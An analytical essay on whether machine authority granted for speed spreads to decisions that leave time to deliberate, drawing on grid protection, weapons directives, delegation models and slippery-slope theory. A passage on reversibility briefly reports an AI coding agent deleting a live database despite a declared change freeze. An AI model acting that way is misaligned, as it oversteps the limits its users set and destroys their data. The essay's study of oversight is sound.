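# Does machine authority justified by speed spread to decisions that leave time to deliberate?

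## What it means to give a machine authority because it is fast

Machines have the authority to make some decisions because people cannot make them in time. When a high-voltage power line short-circuits, for example, a protective relay (a device that monitors current and voltage) detects the fault and trips a circuit breaker, which disconnects the line without a person's approval. With modern equipment this generally takes less than 100 milliseconds, according to ENTSO-E's *Best Protection Practices for HV and EHV AC-Transmission Systems* (2018), a guide from the association of European grid operators. If the fault lasted much longer, nearby power stations could fall out of step with the rest of the grid before a person had fully registered the alarm.

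The same industry takes years to decide where a power line should go. Idaho Power, a utility in the north-western United States, began looking for a route for a 300-mile line between Oregon and Idaho in 2007. Nearly 1,000 people took part in the search, which included 27 advisory team meetings and 15 public meetings, according to Idaho Power's *Boardman to Hemingway Community Advisory Process*. The company considered 49 possible route segments and proposed a route in 2010, and the federal land agency authorised its part in 2017, according to Idaho Power's *Permitting and Schedule*. The Federal Permitting Dashboard dates the application to 19 December 2007, roughly a decade before that authorisation.

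Such waits are fairly common. A new American transmission line takes six and a half years on average to get its permit, according to the Atlantic Council's *Expanding transmission infrastructure to achieve low cost reliable and abundant energy* (2026). SunZia, a 550-mile line from New Mexico to Arizona, took longer. Development began in 2008, construction began in 2023 and the line reached full operation in June 2026, according to Groom's *Biggest ever US clean energy project is complete after nearly two decades* (2026).

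Speed is a good reason to let a relay disconnect a power line, but it is not a reason to let a machine choose the line's route. Many decisions fall between these two. The question is whether the authority people gave machines for their speed has spread to decisions that leave time to think.

### A scale of decision windows

The decision window is the time between when a decision can first be made and when it is too late to make it. The table gives one example for each order of magnitude. The gun in the second row is the US Army's C-RAM, which detects, tracks and fires at incoming rockets and mortar rounds. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article by a US Army lawyer, uses it to show how little an operator's approval can mean. The weeks and months come from SunZia Transmission's *SunZia Southwest Transmission Project* (2026), a progress report on the New Mexico transmission line.

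| Window | Decision | What closes the window | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milliseconds | Disconnect a short-circuited line | Damage and loss of grid stability | Relay |
| Seconds | Fire at an incoming mortar round | Impact | Gun system, with an operator's authorisation |
| Minutes | Relieve an overloaded line | The conductor overheats | Human dispatcher |
| Hours | Restore power to a substation's protection equipment | The standby supply runs out, after 4 to 24 hours | Grid operator's staff |
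| Weeks | Object to a technical study of a new line | A 30-day review period ends | Other members of the regional grid body |
| Months | Approve a new rating for a redesigned line | No fixed end; SunZia's took about eight months | Review group and regional grid body |
| Years | Choose the route of a line | No fixed end | Utility, agencies and the public |

Physics sets the deadline for the fastest decisions. A rule sets it for slower ones, and nothing in particular sets it for the slowest. SunZia's 17 or so years were the time people took, not a limit on the time they had. A New Mexico senator told Groom that five or six years should be enough to reach the right answer. That may well be true, and it may be a reason to use better tools, but nobody could say that the decision would have come too late without a machine to make it.

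Grid engineers already sort decisions this way. Relays handle short circuits. Overloads on overhead lines develop more slowly, and ENTSO-E treats them as normally the dispatcher's job.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on automation describe a person's place in relation to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the machine acts only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, it acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and no person can intervene in time. DiNapoli traces the vocabulary back to a 1965 review for NASA, which described only two cases, control systems with a human in the loop and those without one.

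Whether a human is in the loop or on the loop depends partly on what people permit the machine to do. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission by itself. Its maker, Anduril, has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive, an operator still makes the final decision on each target. The drone could act alone, but somebody had chosen to run it with a human in the loop. People could later reverse that choice without changing the hardware.

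These labels have critics. DiNapoli points out that which label applies depends on how one defines the process. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, and on the loop if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues for dropping the terms for weapons altogether because they falsely imply continuous human oversight, which even conventional weapons do not have.

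DiNapoli's other complaint, that the labels set no standard for what the person contributes, matters more for questions of speed. The C-RAM operator presses a button that authorises the gun to track and destroy the projectile, in a window so short that one former operator thought the task close to the limit of human reaction. This nominally puts a human in the loop. But a person who has a stop button and no time to press it is better counted as out of the loop. *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), by Human Rights Watch and IHRC, a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School, counts some weapons with a human technically on the loop as fully autonomous for much the same reason.

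### Formal and real authority

Economists have a more exact way to describe the gap between the button and the decision. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. In their model a superior holds the right to choose a project and a subordinate recommends one. The superior's expected payoff is

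E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E)

Here B is her benefit from her own favourite project, E is the probability that she informs herself well enough to find it, and g(E) is the disutility of that effort. The subordinate finds his own favourite with probability e, and it brings her on average a fraction α of B. The middle term covers the case where she is uninformed and the best she can do is approve his proposal. She has formal authority throughout, but he has real authority whenever she is uninformed.

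In Aghion and Tirole's model, urgency and overload both shift real authority to subordinates. Urgency leaves the superior little time to investigate, and overload spreads her attention over too many subordinates. Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate goes ahead without approval and the superior can stop him afterwards at a cost. This is effectively a human on the loop, but she will step in only when the mistake is worse than the cost of reversing it.

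A stripped-down version of their urgency model gives a result that bears on slow decisions too. Suppose that every minute of delay forfeits a minute's benefit, and that a superior who checks a proposal needs ten minutes on average to find the best answer, with the same chance of success in each minute. Another minute of checking is worthwhile only while the time left exceeds ten minutes multiplied by α/(1 − α). If the subordinate's proposals are worth half as much to her as the best answer (α = 0.5), she should check whenever more than ten minutes remain. If they are worth nine-tenths as much, she should check only when more than 90 minutes remain. With a full hour in hand she would do best to sign at once. The window is long enough for a person and the approval is empty anyway, because she trusts the source. (The result depends on delay being costly from the start. Where waiting costs nothing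 until a deadline, as in a 30-day review, she has no such reason to sign early.)

The part of Aghion and Tirole's model that concerns information applies to machines, but the part that concerns motivation does not. Subordinates in the model work harder when they expect to get their way, which is one benefit of leaving them alone, but this incentive has no effect on software. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, applies the distinction to AI systems that advise managers, and argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs can gain real authority while the managers keep the formal sign-off.

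### Deadline, rivalry and volume

People who say a machine must decide because it is fast may mean any of three things, which are easy to confuse.

The deadline argument is that a decision must be made in less time than a person needs. The protective relay is the clearest example. ENTSO-E puts the critical time for clearing a fault on the highest-voltage lines at usually less than 150 milliseconds, and more money, more staff or a treaty would not let a dispatcher act that quickly. The time available depends partly on equipment, since a sensor placed further out gives earlier warning of a rocket. But once the equipment is in place, both the time available and the speed of human reactions are physical limits.

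The rivalry argument is that an opponent or competitor who uses machines will act first. Just Security quotes the company Scale AI on "agentic warfare", in which AI agents plan and carry out actions in several steps and give commanders a "decision advantage" at every level. An advantage is relative, so if both sides double their speed, neither gains one and both have less time to think. Both sides are physically able to slow down, but neither can count on the other to do so. Agreements and rules can in principle change this, though it can be very hard.

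The volume argument is that there are more cases than the available people can handle. Work (2021), in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*, gives the example of a bomb that releases 40 small munitions, each of which finds its own armoured vehicle. Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, writes that keeping a human in the loop would take 40 operators, one for each munition. This is a staffing limit that more money could in principle remove. Volume can also be a problem when decisions aren't urgent. Park lists triage among the attractions of AI for managers, since software can sort incoming cases that nobody has the attention to read.

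In practice, people mix the three arguments. Work bases his figure of 40 operators on the observation that the munitions strike within seconds of release, so one person could not look at several in turn. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the US directive on such weapons, exempts certain supervised defensive systems from senior review when they intercept "time-critical or saturation attacks", a phrase that combines deadline and volume. The general in charge of North American air defence told senators in 2020, in testimony that DiNapoli quotes, that the military should move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. He gave as his reason the "speed of relevance", which could mean any of the three.

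One way to distinguish arguments for giving a machine authority because it is fast is to ask what would remove the need for the machine. If more staff would, the argument is about volume. If a slower opponent would, it is about rivalry. The argument rests on a physical limit only if neither would, and this is the only case in which the time available to decide determines whether the machine is needed.

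### Creep, and how to recognise it

Creep is the spread of machine authority beyond the conditions that first justified it, without a new decision to extend it. Finding it requires comparing the same kind of authority at two dates. Creep has occurred if, by the later date, all three of these conditions hold: the decision window is longer, either because the original decision now leaves more time or because the machine has moved on to slower decisions; the machine's authority has stayed the same or grown; and the people responsible still cite speed as the reason for it. If the window is as short as ever, the original argument still applies. If the people responsible now cite wages or accuracy, something other than speed is probably driving the change.

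SAGE was the computer network that directed American air defence from the late 1950s. According to Work, it at first tracked aircraft and highlighted which defences could reach them, and operators gave the orders. Later it could send updates to the units that would shoot, with no person in between. The machine's role clearly grew. But the test requires knowing the time available before and after the change and the reason for it, and Work gives neither, so creep remains only a possibility.

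A deliberate extension is something else, even when it goes far. The Department of Defense's 2012 version of the directive limited the exemption for time-critical and saturation attacks to the defence of manned installations and manned platforms. The Department of Defense added a further exemption in 2023, for supervised systems that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles, and the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks is missing from it. An analyst told Breaking Defense that the change made an armed robot dog easier to develop. Authority has moved past its original reason here, but officials wrote the change down and signed it, so it is not creep. The 2023 text also contains a rule against the real thing: if an approved weapon's missions, surroundings or targets change so much that they fall outside the original approval, it must go back for senior review. (In 2026 the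 White House ordered a review of the whole directive within 90 days, as Just Security reported.)

Authority can also grow when the time available for a decision stays the same. A machine may go from stopping things to choosing among them. An automatic stop, such as a tripped breaker, leaves the next decision to people, whereas each of Work's 40 munitions picks a target. There are small steps in between. For example, ENTSO-E recommends that equipment on many high-voltage networks also reconnect a line by itself after certain faults.

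Authority to target objects may spread to targeting people. As written, the American exemption for urgent defence has not extended to people, since the 2012 version ruled out selecting humans as targets and the 2023 version covers only "materiel".

A real veto may also become a nominal one, which is the hardest of these changes to detect because every document stays the same. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often the superior overrules the subordinate, but warn that a subordinate who expects a refusal will not make the proposal. With machines, the count is also ambiguous, because an operator who never overrules the system may be supervising an excellent one or may have stopped checking its recommendations. Telling these apart requires knowing how long the operator had for each decision and what information was available besides the machine's recommendation.

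## The view that speed justifies a limited delegation and no more

Some people accept that a machine should decide when a person cannot do so in time, but think this doesn't justify giving it authority over decisions that leave more time. On this view, the machine should lose its authority once a person has enough time to decide. The best worked example is a decision that a pilot has a second or two to make.

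### An engine failure during take-off

If an engine fails while an airliner is accelerating down the runway, the pilot must either continue the take-off or abort it. The standard rule is based on a speed called V1, which depends on the aircraft's weight and the length of the runway, among other things. If the aircraft is still below V1, the pilot should abort; otherwise, the pilot should take off and then make an emergency landing.

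The rule is simple, but the pilot has hardly any time to apply it. According to Inagaki's handbook chapter *Adaptive Automation* (2003), the pilot has one or two seconds to notice the alert, understand the situation, decide, and start slowing the aircraft. The alert may be false, and a burst tyre or a bird strike can produce similar symptoms. The pilot must also respond to the same "Engine failure" alert by stopping if it comes just before V1 and by continuing the takeoff if it comes just after.

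Inagaki built a probability model of this decision in which the sensor sometimes raises a false alert, the pilot sometimes misreads the situation or hesitates, and the harm from a wrong or late decision varies with the circumstances. He used it to work out who should have authority if the aim is to minimize the expected loss. The answer changes during the take-off run. Far below V1, the pilot should decide. Very close to V1, the computer should decide if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. Between the two, it depends on the situation. Inagaki stressed in a 2000 paper on the model that this result rules out both full automation and leaving every such decision to the pilot.

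The result conflicts with the principle, held by many designers of automation, that a human must always have the final authority, but only for a moment. The argument does not justify giving the computer any authority over where to land afterwards, which the crew has longer to think about.

An obvious alternative is to help the pilot decide faster. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" instead of "Engine failure", so that the pilot no longer had to interpret the alert. It worked better than the conventional display. But Inagaki reports that decisions were less accurate with better displays alone than when authority passed between pilot and computer. Also, a pilot who obeys an "Abort" message without time to check it has only formal authority, in Aghion and Tirole's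 sense, while the computer has real authority.

### A rule for when to delegate

Inagaki's reasoning can be boiled down to a simple rule. Let T be the length of the decision window and F(T) the chance that a person finishes deciding within it. Let h be the chance that the person decides correctly if they finish in time, and m the chance that the machine decides correctly. Suppose that the machine always finishes in time and that missing the deadline counts as failure. The person then succeeds only by being both in time and right, which has a probability of h × F(T). So people should delegate the decision when

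m > h × F(T)

All the numbers here are only for illustration. With m = 0.90 and h = 0.98, the person is the better judge. If the person has a 30 per cent chance of finishing within two seconds, they succeed 29 per cent of the time, so the machine should decide. If they have a 99 per cent chance of finishing within a minute, they succeed 97 per cent of the time, so they should decide themselves. The middle row of the table comes from fitting a lognormal curve, a common shape for response times, to the other two rows.

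| Window | Chance the person finishes | Person alone | Machine alone | Person first, machine at the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| 20 seconds | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| 1 minute | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

The last column shows a third option, in which the person tries first and the machine acts only if the person has not decided by the deadline. This succeeds with probability h × F(T) + m × (1 − F(T)), which is higher than for either of the other options whenever the person is the better judge and has some chance of finishing. It is probably the strongest form of limited delegation, because the machine decides only the cases that the person would have missed. Inagaki describes a similar system for combat aircraft, which warns the pilot to pull up before a collision with the ground and takes control only if the pilot does not respond.

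The third option assumes that the machine can safely wait until the last moment, and that people try just as hard when they know they have a backup. The second assumption is doubtful. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, an article on AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites evidence that both experts and novices grow complacent when they supervise a machine that is usually right.

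The window for a decision may not have to be that short. Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, criticise systems that make one rigid choice between asking a person and acting alone. They propose planned sequences that can pass a decision back and forth between person and system and postpone the deadline. They used the method for over six months in Electric Elves, a set of software assistants for a research group. If an assistant was unsure whether its user would reach a meeting on time, it could ask the user, delay the meeting while it waited, and decide by itself if no answer came. Such a delay is a minor inconvenience for a meeting but impossible for an aircraft approaching V1.

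People also seem to care about how a machine uses its authority. *Authority and Responsibility in Human-Machine Systems* (Inagaki and Sheridan, 2012) discusses driving simulator experiments in which drivers readily accepted a car that braked for them when they had failed to brake. They were less willing to accept one that blocked their lane changes, even though it prevented more accidents than a warning did. Inagaki and Sheridan suggest that people will let a machine do what they failed to do, but resist one that forbids what they have chosen. If so, drivers' preferences fit the view that speed justifies only a limited delegation.

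### When there is time, only accuracy is left

As F(T) approaches 1, the rule becomes m > h, so the deadline no longer matters and the decision depends only on whether the machine is more accurate than the human.

*Separating Decision Time from Decision Quality in the Real-Time Gap* (2026) describes a simulated conveyor belt on which software had 400 milliseconds to decide whether to reject each part, and a part without a decision passed by default. It compares a very accurate program with a second program trained to imitate it. Delaying the accurate program by up to 380 milliseconds made no difference to its performance. The imitator let through 11.2 per cent of the defective parts even with no added delay, so before the deadline its main problem was the quality of its decisions. With delays of 400 milliseconds or more, every decision came too late and the two programs did equally badly.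 Both deciders were machines, but a person who already had enough time would likewise gain nothing from deciding faster.

Researchers who study when software should pass a decision to a human often leave out time. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard rule, which is to give a case to the person if the person is more likely than the model to be right about it. This rule again compares m with h, but case by case. The paper shows that the rule is hard to apply because whoever assigns the cases must know where each side is better. This becomes impossible when the person relies on information that the system cannot observe, as in the paper's example of a doctor who has treated a patient for years.

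The value of h can also change. Zhang, Rosewarne and Nguyen (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, point out that existing methods mostly treat human performance as constant, although people get worse as they tire. Their system accounts for how much work the person has already done. The case for the machine can therefore grow stronger over a long shift, even if the decision window stays the same.

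Anyone who wants a machine to make decisions that leave time to deliberate needs evidence of its accuracy, and speed is no substitute for that evidence. This is the main claim of the limited view, and I think it is correct but incomplete.

But the rule allows more delegation as machines become more accurate, even if people get no slower. The person should decide once F(T) is greater than m/h, and this threshold rises with m. In the example, the break-even point is about 20 seconds when m is 0.90 and about a minute when m is 0.97. If m reaches 0.98, no window is long enough for the person to do better. Someone who wants speed to be the only reason for delegation therefore has to add a condition, for example that the machine may decide only if most people would miss the deadline, however accurate the machine is.

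### How people stay responsible

If nobody can approve an action in time, somebody can still decide beforehand what the machine may do. Ghanem calls such pre-authorised limits an "action envelope". A named person sets out which actions the machine may take at speed and within what bounds. People must be able to reverse those actions within a time the organisation can tolerate, and they audit a sample of the actions afterwards. Any action outside the limits must wait for approval, and if it cannot wait, the machine may not take it.

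That last provision goes further than the delegation rule, which is based on the assumption that a person or a machine must decide. Sometimes it is better to miss the deadline and accept the loss.

Reversibility matters at least as much as speed here. Under Ghanem's scheme, a machine may block a suspicious source of network traffic by itself if the block expires automatically, but a person must approve new code that controls who can log in. Ghanem also describes an AI coding agent that deleted a live database in 2025, although its users had declared a freeze on changes. The freeze did not stop the agent, but the platform undid the damage by recovering the data from a snapshot.

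Nobody can take back a shot, however, so weapons need something else. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful human command*, proposes an "advance control directive", in which a commander would state what an autonomous system may do while nobody is able to intervene. The idea comes from medicine, where a patient uses an advance care directive to state which treatments they would want if they could no longer decide for themselves.

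Most of the work comes before the directive is signed. The commander, lawyers, and specialists in simulation and technology would rehearse the mission on computers. In rehearsal, they would slow down fast operations, such as automatic responses to a cyberattack, until people could work through each decision. They would then set the options and the conditions that trigger them. The directive would record the types of mission it covers, the conditions it assumes, the commander's attitude to risk, and who is responsible for what. The system would also keep records for review after the action. Devitt argues that an autonomous weapon should have such a directive if its use is justified, but does not argue that any particular weapon is justified.

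Devitt also applies the standards for medical consent to commanders. A patient's directive carries more weight if the patient understood the options and discussed them at length with experts. Similarly, a commander who received only the facts that suited someone else's agenda could not be morally responsible for what followed. This test would rule out signing as a formality.

As Devitt admits, much evidence shows that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes quickly and no conversation can cover every possibility. Devitt replies that people can restrict a machine to the functions they can plan for. That seems plausible for a system that shoots down rockets over a base, but much less so for one that spends weeks in an unpredictable place.

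Another problem with the analogy is that a patient signs for their own body, while a commander signs for other people's. Devitt answers that commanders also take a risk, since they may face legal responsibility or suffer moral injury, meaning lasting distress over harm they helped to cause. That risk gives commanders a reason to be careful, but it doesn't give the people who could be harmed any say in the decision.

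### Who sets the limits, and who checks the window?

Devitt and Ghanem differ on the first question. Devitt wants the commander who prepares and signs the directive to know the system intimately. Ghanem gives the power to set limits to an "accountable owner" who is independent of the team that builds or operates the models. Both positions have merit, because people who use a system every day know best what it can do but also gain most from wide limits.

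Ghanem adds a useful safeguard against creep. Only people may change the limits, and the organisation records by name who approved each widening. The review rule in the US directive on autonomous weapons has a similar purpose. An openly approved extension still adds to the machine's authority, even though it is not creep, and Ghanem expects organisations to handle more work by widening the limits.

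Ghanem does not confine machine authority to urgent decisions either. The highest level in the framework, at which people may learn of an action only afterwards, has no condition about time. The machine may act alone if errors would do little harm, people can quickly undo them, an independent check exists, and attackers cannot easily manipulate the inputs. Ghanem also accepts the volume argument, that large numbers of cases are a reason for more autonomy. This may all be sensible, but somebody who starts from the need for speed can end up with a system in which machines also make decisions that leave time to deliberate.

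The second question is harder because a window can look short for reasons unrelated to physics. Engineers can calculate V1 from the aircraft and the runway, but many other deadlines depend on how busy people are. Suppose a reviewer needs five minutes per case and each case must be settled within an hour. The reviewer can handle 12 cases that arrive together, but will miss the deadline for the thirteenth. F(T) has fallen for that case although T is still an hour, and a second reviewer would solve the problem. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) similarly argues that when software refers cases to scarce experts, the burden of a referral depends on the state of the queue. Machines have queues too, and in the conveyor simulation some decisions came late mainly because the researchers were running several simulations on one computer.

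The burden of asking a person can also be mistaken for a lack of time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an AI agent that weighs the harm of delay against the burden of interrupting a person and taking up their time. If interruptions are burdensome enough, the agent should decide for itself even with hours to spare. That might be efficient, but it justifies delegation by the burden on people rather than by the need for speed.

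A machine can even use up the time a person has to respond. Inagaki and Sheridan consider a computer that warns drivers of danger. If it waited to collect more information, it would raise fewer false alarms but leave the driver less time to react. Improving the computer's accuracy in this way would lower F(T), and so strengthen the case for letting it brake by itself.

To check this, Ghanem proposes that organisations measure the ratio of the decision window to the time a competent person needs, and track how long reviews actually take and how many cases are waiting. If the team that wants the automation supplies the figures, someone else should probably review them. It would also help to ask what the ratio would be with twice the staff.

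Devitt's list of what a directive should contain does not include how long a person would have needed to decide. The proposal covers fast operations and also slow ones, such as long underwater surveillance missions during which a person's attention would wander. Boredom is a real problem, and rehearsing such a mission at higher speed may well be a good way to plan it. But boredom is a different reason to delegate than lack of time, and a directive that allows delegation for either reason cannot confine machines to urgent decisions.

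### Errors of unequal cost, and who answers for them

The delegation rule treats every failure as equally bad, but a wrong action may be far worse than none. If a missed deadline counts as a loss of 1 and a wrong decision as a loss of k, the machine's expected loss is (1 − m) × k, and the person's is F(T) × (1 − h) × k + (1 − F(T)). At two seconds, with the same numbers as before, this gives 0.10k for the machine and 0.006k + 0.70 for the person. The two are equal when k is about 7.4. If a wrong decision is ten times as bad as a missed deadline, the person should keep the decision, even though they will run out of time in 70 per cent of cases.

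What happens when nobody decides therefore matters a great deal. If people can make the default safe, k rises and the need to delegate falls. On the conveyor belt, the default was to pass every part, including the defective ones, which made late decisions harmful. If the belt had stopped when no decision arrived, a late decision would have had different consequences.

Inagaki and Sheridan's comparison of warnings with automatic braking shows the same trade-off. Automatic braking prevents an accident if the computer correctly recognises both the danger and the driver's failure to brake. A warning also needs the driver to respond, so it can never prevent accidents more reliably. But if the computer detects a danger when the road is clear, a warning is a nuisance, while braking may cause a rear-end collision. Inagaki and Sheridan add that engineers tend to prefer false alarms to missed dangers,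 which matters more when the alarm triggers the brakes.

The rule does not account for who is accountable. Two arrangements can have the same success rate but differ in who answers for a mistake. Inagaki and Sheridan think it may be unwise to blame an operator who had no time to act merely because the operator held all the authority on paper. This supports limited delegation, which keeps people from being held responsible for things they could not have done. But the 1968 Convention on Road Traffic requires drivers to have their vehicles under control in all circumstances, which on a strict reading would forbid a car to brake for itself. Aerospace America's *Professor Amy Pritchett calls for team autonomy to safeguard global airspace* reports a similar complaint from Pritchett, who sees a gap between authority and responsibility in current aviation regulations.

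If the operator should not bear the blame, the question remains who should. Devitt describes legislation under consideration in Australia that would make the company behind a self-driving system liable for the system's errors while it is driving, and the human liable after taking over. Devitt does not want the same for weapons, arguing that acts of war are political and that specific people in the chain of command must therefore be responsible for them. The commander who signed the directive would then answer for a decision that the machine made later, in circumstances the commander may not have foreseen.

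## The view that the speed argument opens the way to wider machine authority

Somebody who fully accepts the case for limited delegation might still oppose the first delegation to a machine, because other people will later decide where the limit lies. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) defines a slippery slope as any situation in which decision A, which a person might like, materially raises the chance that others will bring about decision B, which that person opposes. Here, A is letting a machine make a decision when people have no time to deliberate, and B is extending that authority to decisions that leave them plenty of time.

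A common reply is that people who can limit machine authority to urgent decisions today will also be able to do so tomorrow. Volokh, an American law professor, points out that different people may be deciding by then. The delegation rule draws a clear line between urgent decisions and those that leave time to deliberate, but this is little help if a later government or manager sees the line and prefers to cross it. The risk depends on whether giving machines authority over urgent decisions changes the circumstances in which those later people choose, and it could do so in several ways.

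### Use sets the standard

Bode and Huelss (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, distinguish fundamental norms from procedural norms. Fundamental norms, such as human rights, concern what is morally right. Procedural norms, such as efficiency or obedience to orders, concern what works inside an organisation. Bode and Huelss argue that procedures can shape fundamental norms, whereas scholars have generally assumed that states debate those norms first and procedures then put them into practice. An armed force adopts a practice because it is effective, the practice becomes routine, and the routine then shapes what the public norm means.

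Practice could plausibly shape what human control of weapons means, since many governments endorse it in some form but few say exactly what it requires. If crews spend decades supervising guns that leave them a few seconds to object, a few seconds of supervision may come to count as human control. People may then apply the same standard to a weapon that would have allowed them an hour.

Bode (2025), in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, finds reduced human control in three kinds of military system, drawing partly on weapons catalogues compiled with Tom Watts. Operators of air defence systems often have only a couple of seconds to decide. Loitering munitions are drones that hover over an area and then explode into a target, and the anti-personnel models Bode and Watts examined can stay up for between 15 minutes and six hours. Decision-support software, which can suggest targets,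 is used at even earlier stages. Bode concludes that states appear to accept reduced human control as appropriate in all three, and that nobody intended this result.

Systems further down this list generally leave more time to think, although a drone's operator may still have only moments when the target is moving. This is the pattern one would expect if the speed argument had spread. But Bode does not show that accepting the first kind of system led states to accept the others, or that armed forces justified the slower systems by speed.

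The clearest example in the 2018 article is American drone strikes, which Bode and Huelss argue became a normal way to fight terrorism through repeated use. They cite a 2013 poll in which 75 per cent of American voters approved of the strikes. This example has a different weakness, because people fly those drones by remote control and decide when to fire. It suggests that practice can change what the public accepts, but it does not show that practice widens the authority of machines.

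Using a weapon can also turn people against it. Bode and Huelss note that comprehensive regulation of chemical and nuclear weapons came only after armies had used them. Some procedural norms also favour human control. Armed forces are organised around control, and the United States has cancelled several autonomous weapon programmes despite spending considerable sums on them.

The mechanism therefore seems to depend on a vague rule and little public attention. Bode blames the decline in human control partly on a failure to specify what the humans are supposed to do, such as catch errors, stop the system in an emergency, slow decisions down or answer for the result. A rule that gave an operator at least ten minutes to review each target would leave much less to be decided in practice.

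### Cheaper, more familiar, or too small to fight

Volokh describes how one policy can lead to another without anyone changing their moral views. Suppose a city considers putting video cameras on its street lamps. Among voters, 20 per cent oppose any cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it. But 30 per cent of each group that wants cameras think any such system is too expensive. A proposal for cameras with face recognition therefore gets 42 per cent of the vote and fails, while one for plain cameras gets 56 per cent and passes. Once the cameras are up, adding face recognition costs little, so the objection to the expense disappears and 60 per cent vote for it.

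The voters who wanted only plain cameras lost because they voted for them. Volokh suggests checking whether a first step will give a government information, tools, experience or legal powers that make a later step cheaper.

Weapons fit this description fairly well. Bode and Huelss write that many existing platforms could arguably be made more autonomous with only a software update, and Bode finds that most loitering munitions appear to have a latent ability to attack without a person's approval. If a military has already paid for the sensors and the targeting software, removing the person from the decision costs very little.

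The mechanism works only if the first system is useful for the second task and cost was the obstacle to that task. A protective relay meets neither condition. The equipment that trips a circuit breaker does not help choose a power line's route, and the price of relays never kept anyone from automating that choice. Designers can also deliberately keep the second step expensive. In Volokh's example, the city could buy cameras that are incompatible with face recognition software.

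A first step can also change attitudes. Most people have no time to study most policies, so they may reasonably treat legality as evidence that something is acceptable. In a survey that Volokh cites, support for racial preferences in federal contracting rose from 43 to 57 per cent when respondents learned that Congress had enacted them. Volokh expects this effect to be stronger when people have no firm views, trust the institution that made the decision, and think the subject needs expertise. Automatic controls on a power grid probably meet all three conditions. Autonomous weapons are also a subject for experts, but many people already have firm views about them.

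A further difficulty is that someone who remembers that a machine may fire at incoming rockets because people are too slow has learned nothing that favours machines for slow decisions. The permission makes people more willing to accept machines for those decisions only if they remember it but forget the reason.

Finally, a step may be too small to provoke much resistance. Volokh gives the example of a ban on .50-calibre rifles, which few people own. Hardly anyone has a reason to study the proposal, the media have little interest in it, and a person who fights it may look like an extremist. Opponents who would have defeated one large change can lose to a series of small ones. Small steps work best when the supporters are committed and the opponents are not. If the opponents are willing to fight every time, Volokh notes, it may be easier to raise a tax from 20 to 40 per cent in one step than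 in ten.

How quickly machine authority spreads depends heavily on how often the rules are revised. Suppose each revision makes the longest decision window in which a machine may act 10% longer. It would take 36 revisions to get from two seconds to a minute, and another 43 to reach an hour. If revisions came 11 years apart, as the 2012 and 2023 versions of the US directive on autonomous weapons did, reaching a minute would take almost four centuries. A company that revised its software every month would get there in three years.

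### Function creep

Sometimes a system's function changes without anyone voting on it. Koops (2021), in *The concept of function creep*, defines function creep as a change in what a data-processing system is properly for, which transforms the system without people noticing and is therefore open to dispute. This definition excludes doing more of the same thing, which is not transformative, and publicly announced redesigns, which are not hard to perceive. According to Tilburg University's *TILT seminar*, the announcement of a talk by Koops, function creep differs from innovation because people do not sufficiently acknowledge that the change is transformative and needs discussion.

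American Social Security numbers are a familiar case of a system gaining new uses. Volokh writes that the government introduced them with an assurance that they would not serve as national identity numbers, but that once it had paid for the numbering system, using them for many other purposes became tempting.

Function creep requires that a system can do more than its original job, and that the people entitled to object do not recognise that its use has changed. An essay from the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, argues that algorithmic systems inherently meet the first condition. It argues that such systems normally develop by gaining new uses, and that writers such as Koops are wrong to treat this as an exception. If this is right, regulators have little excuse for being surprised by new uses. Function creep would also be easier to prevent, since an organisation that expects new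 uses can require approval for each one.

Koops's concept of function creep overlaps only partly with the creep of machine authority. Koops is concerned with what a system does, while creep in authority also depends on how long people have to decide. Software that blocks suspicious network traffic and later starts to rank employees for dismissal has changed its function and moved to a slower decision. If a new radar gives a crew ten minutes' warning instead of ten seconds, and the gun still fires by itself, the gun's function is the same. But if the crew's superiors still cite speed to justify the gun's authority, that authority has outlasted the reason for it.

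### Faster machines and busier people

David Woods, an engineer who studies how people and machines work together, is associated with the law of stretched systems. Under this law, people soon exploit any increase in how much a system can do or how fast it can work, so the system ends up as stretched as before. Like Parkinson's law, it is a generalisation from experience and has obvious exceptions.

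Take again the reviewer who can handle 12 cases in an hour. Suppose new software prepares the files and halves the time each case needs. The manager could keep sending 12 cases, which would leave the reviewer half an hour to look harder at the difficult ones, or send 24, which would keep the reviewer as busy as before. If the manager gets used to the new pace and sends 30, six cases will miss the deadline. Somebody may then propose letting the software settle those six by itself because the reviewer is too slow.

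This proposal is about volume, although it sounds like an argument about deadlines. The first piece of automation helped create the need for the second.

Military decision-making offers some support for this view. Bode reports that decision-support software also speeds up the whole process, which leaves people less time to exercise judgement. *Letting Go of the Loop* (Heins, 2018) mentions control stations for remotely piloted aircraft, where space is not limited as it is in a cockpit. Some have as many as nine screens, far more than the operators can monitor effectively.

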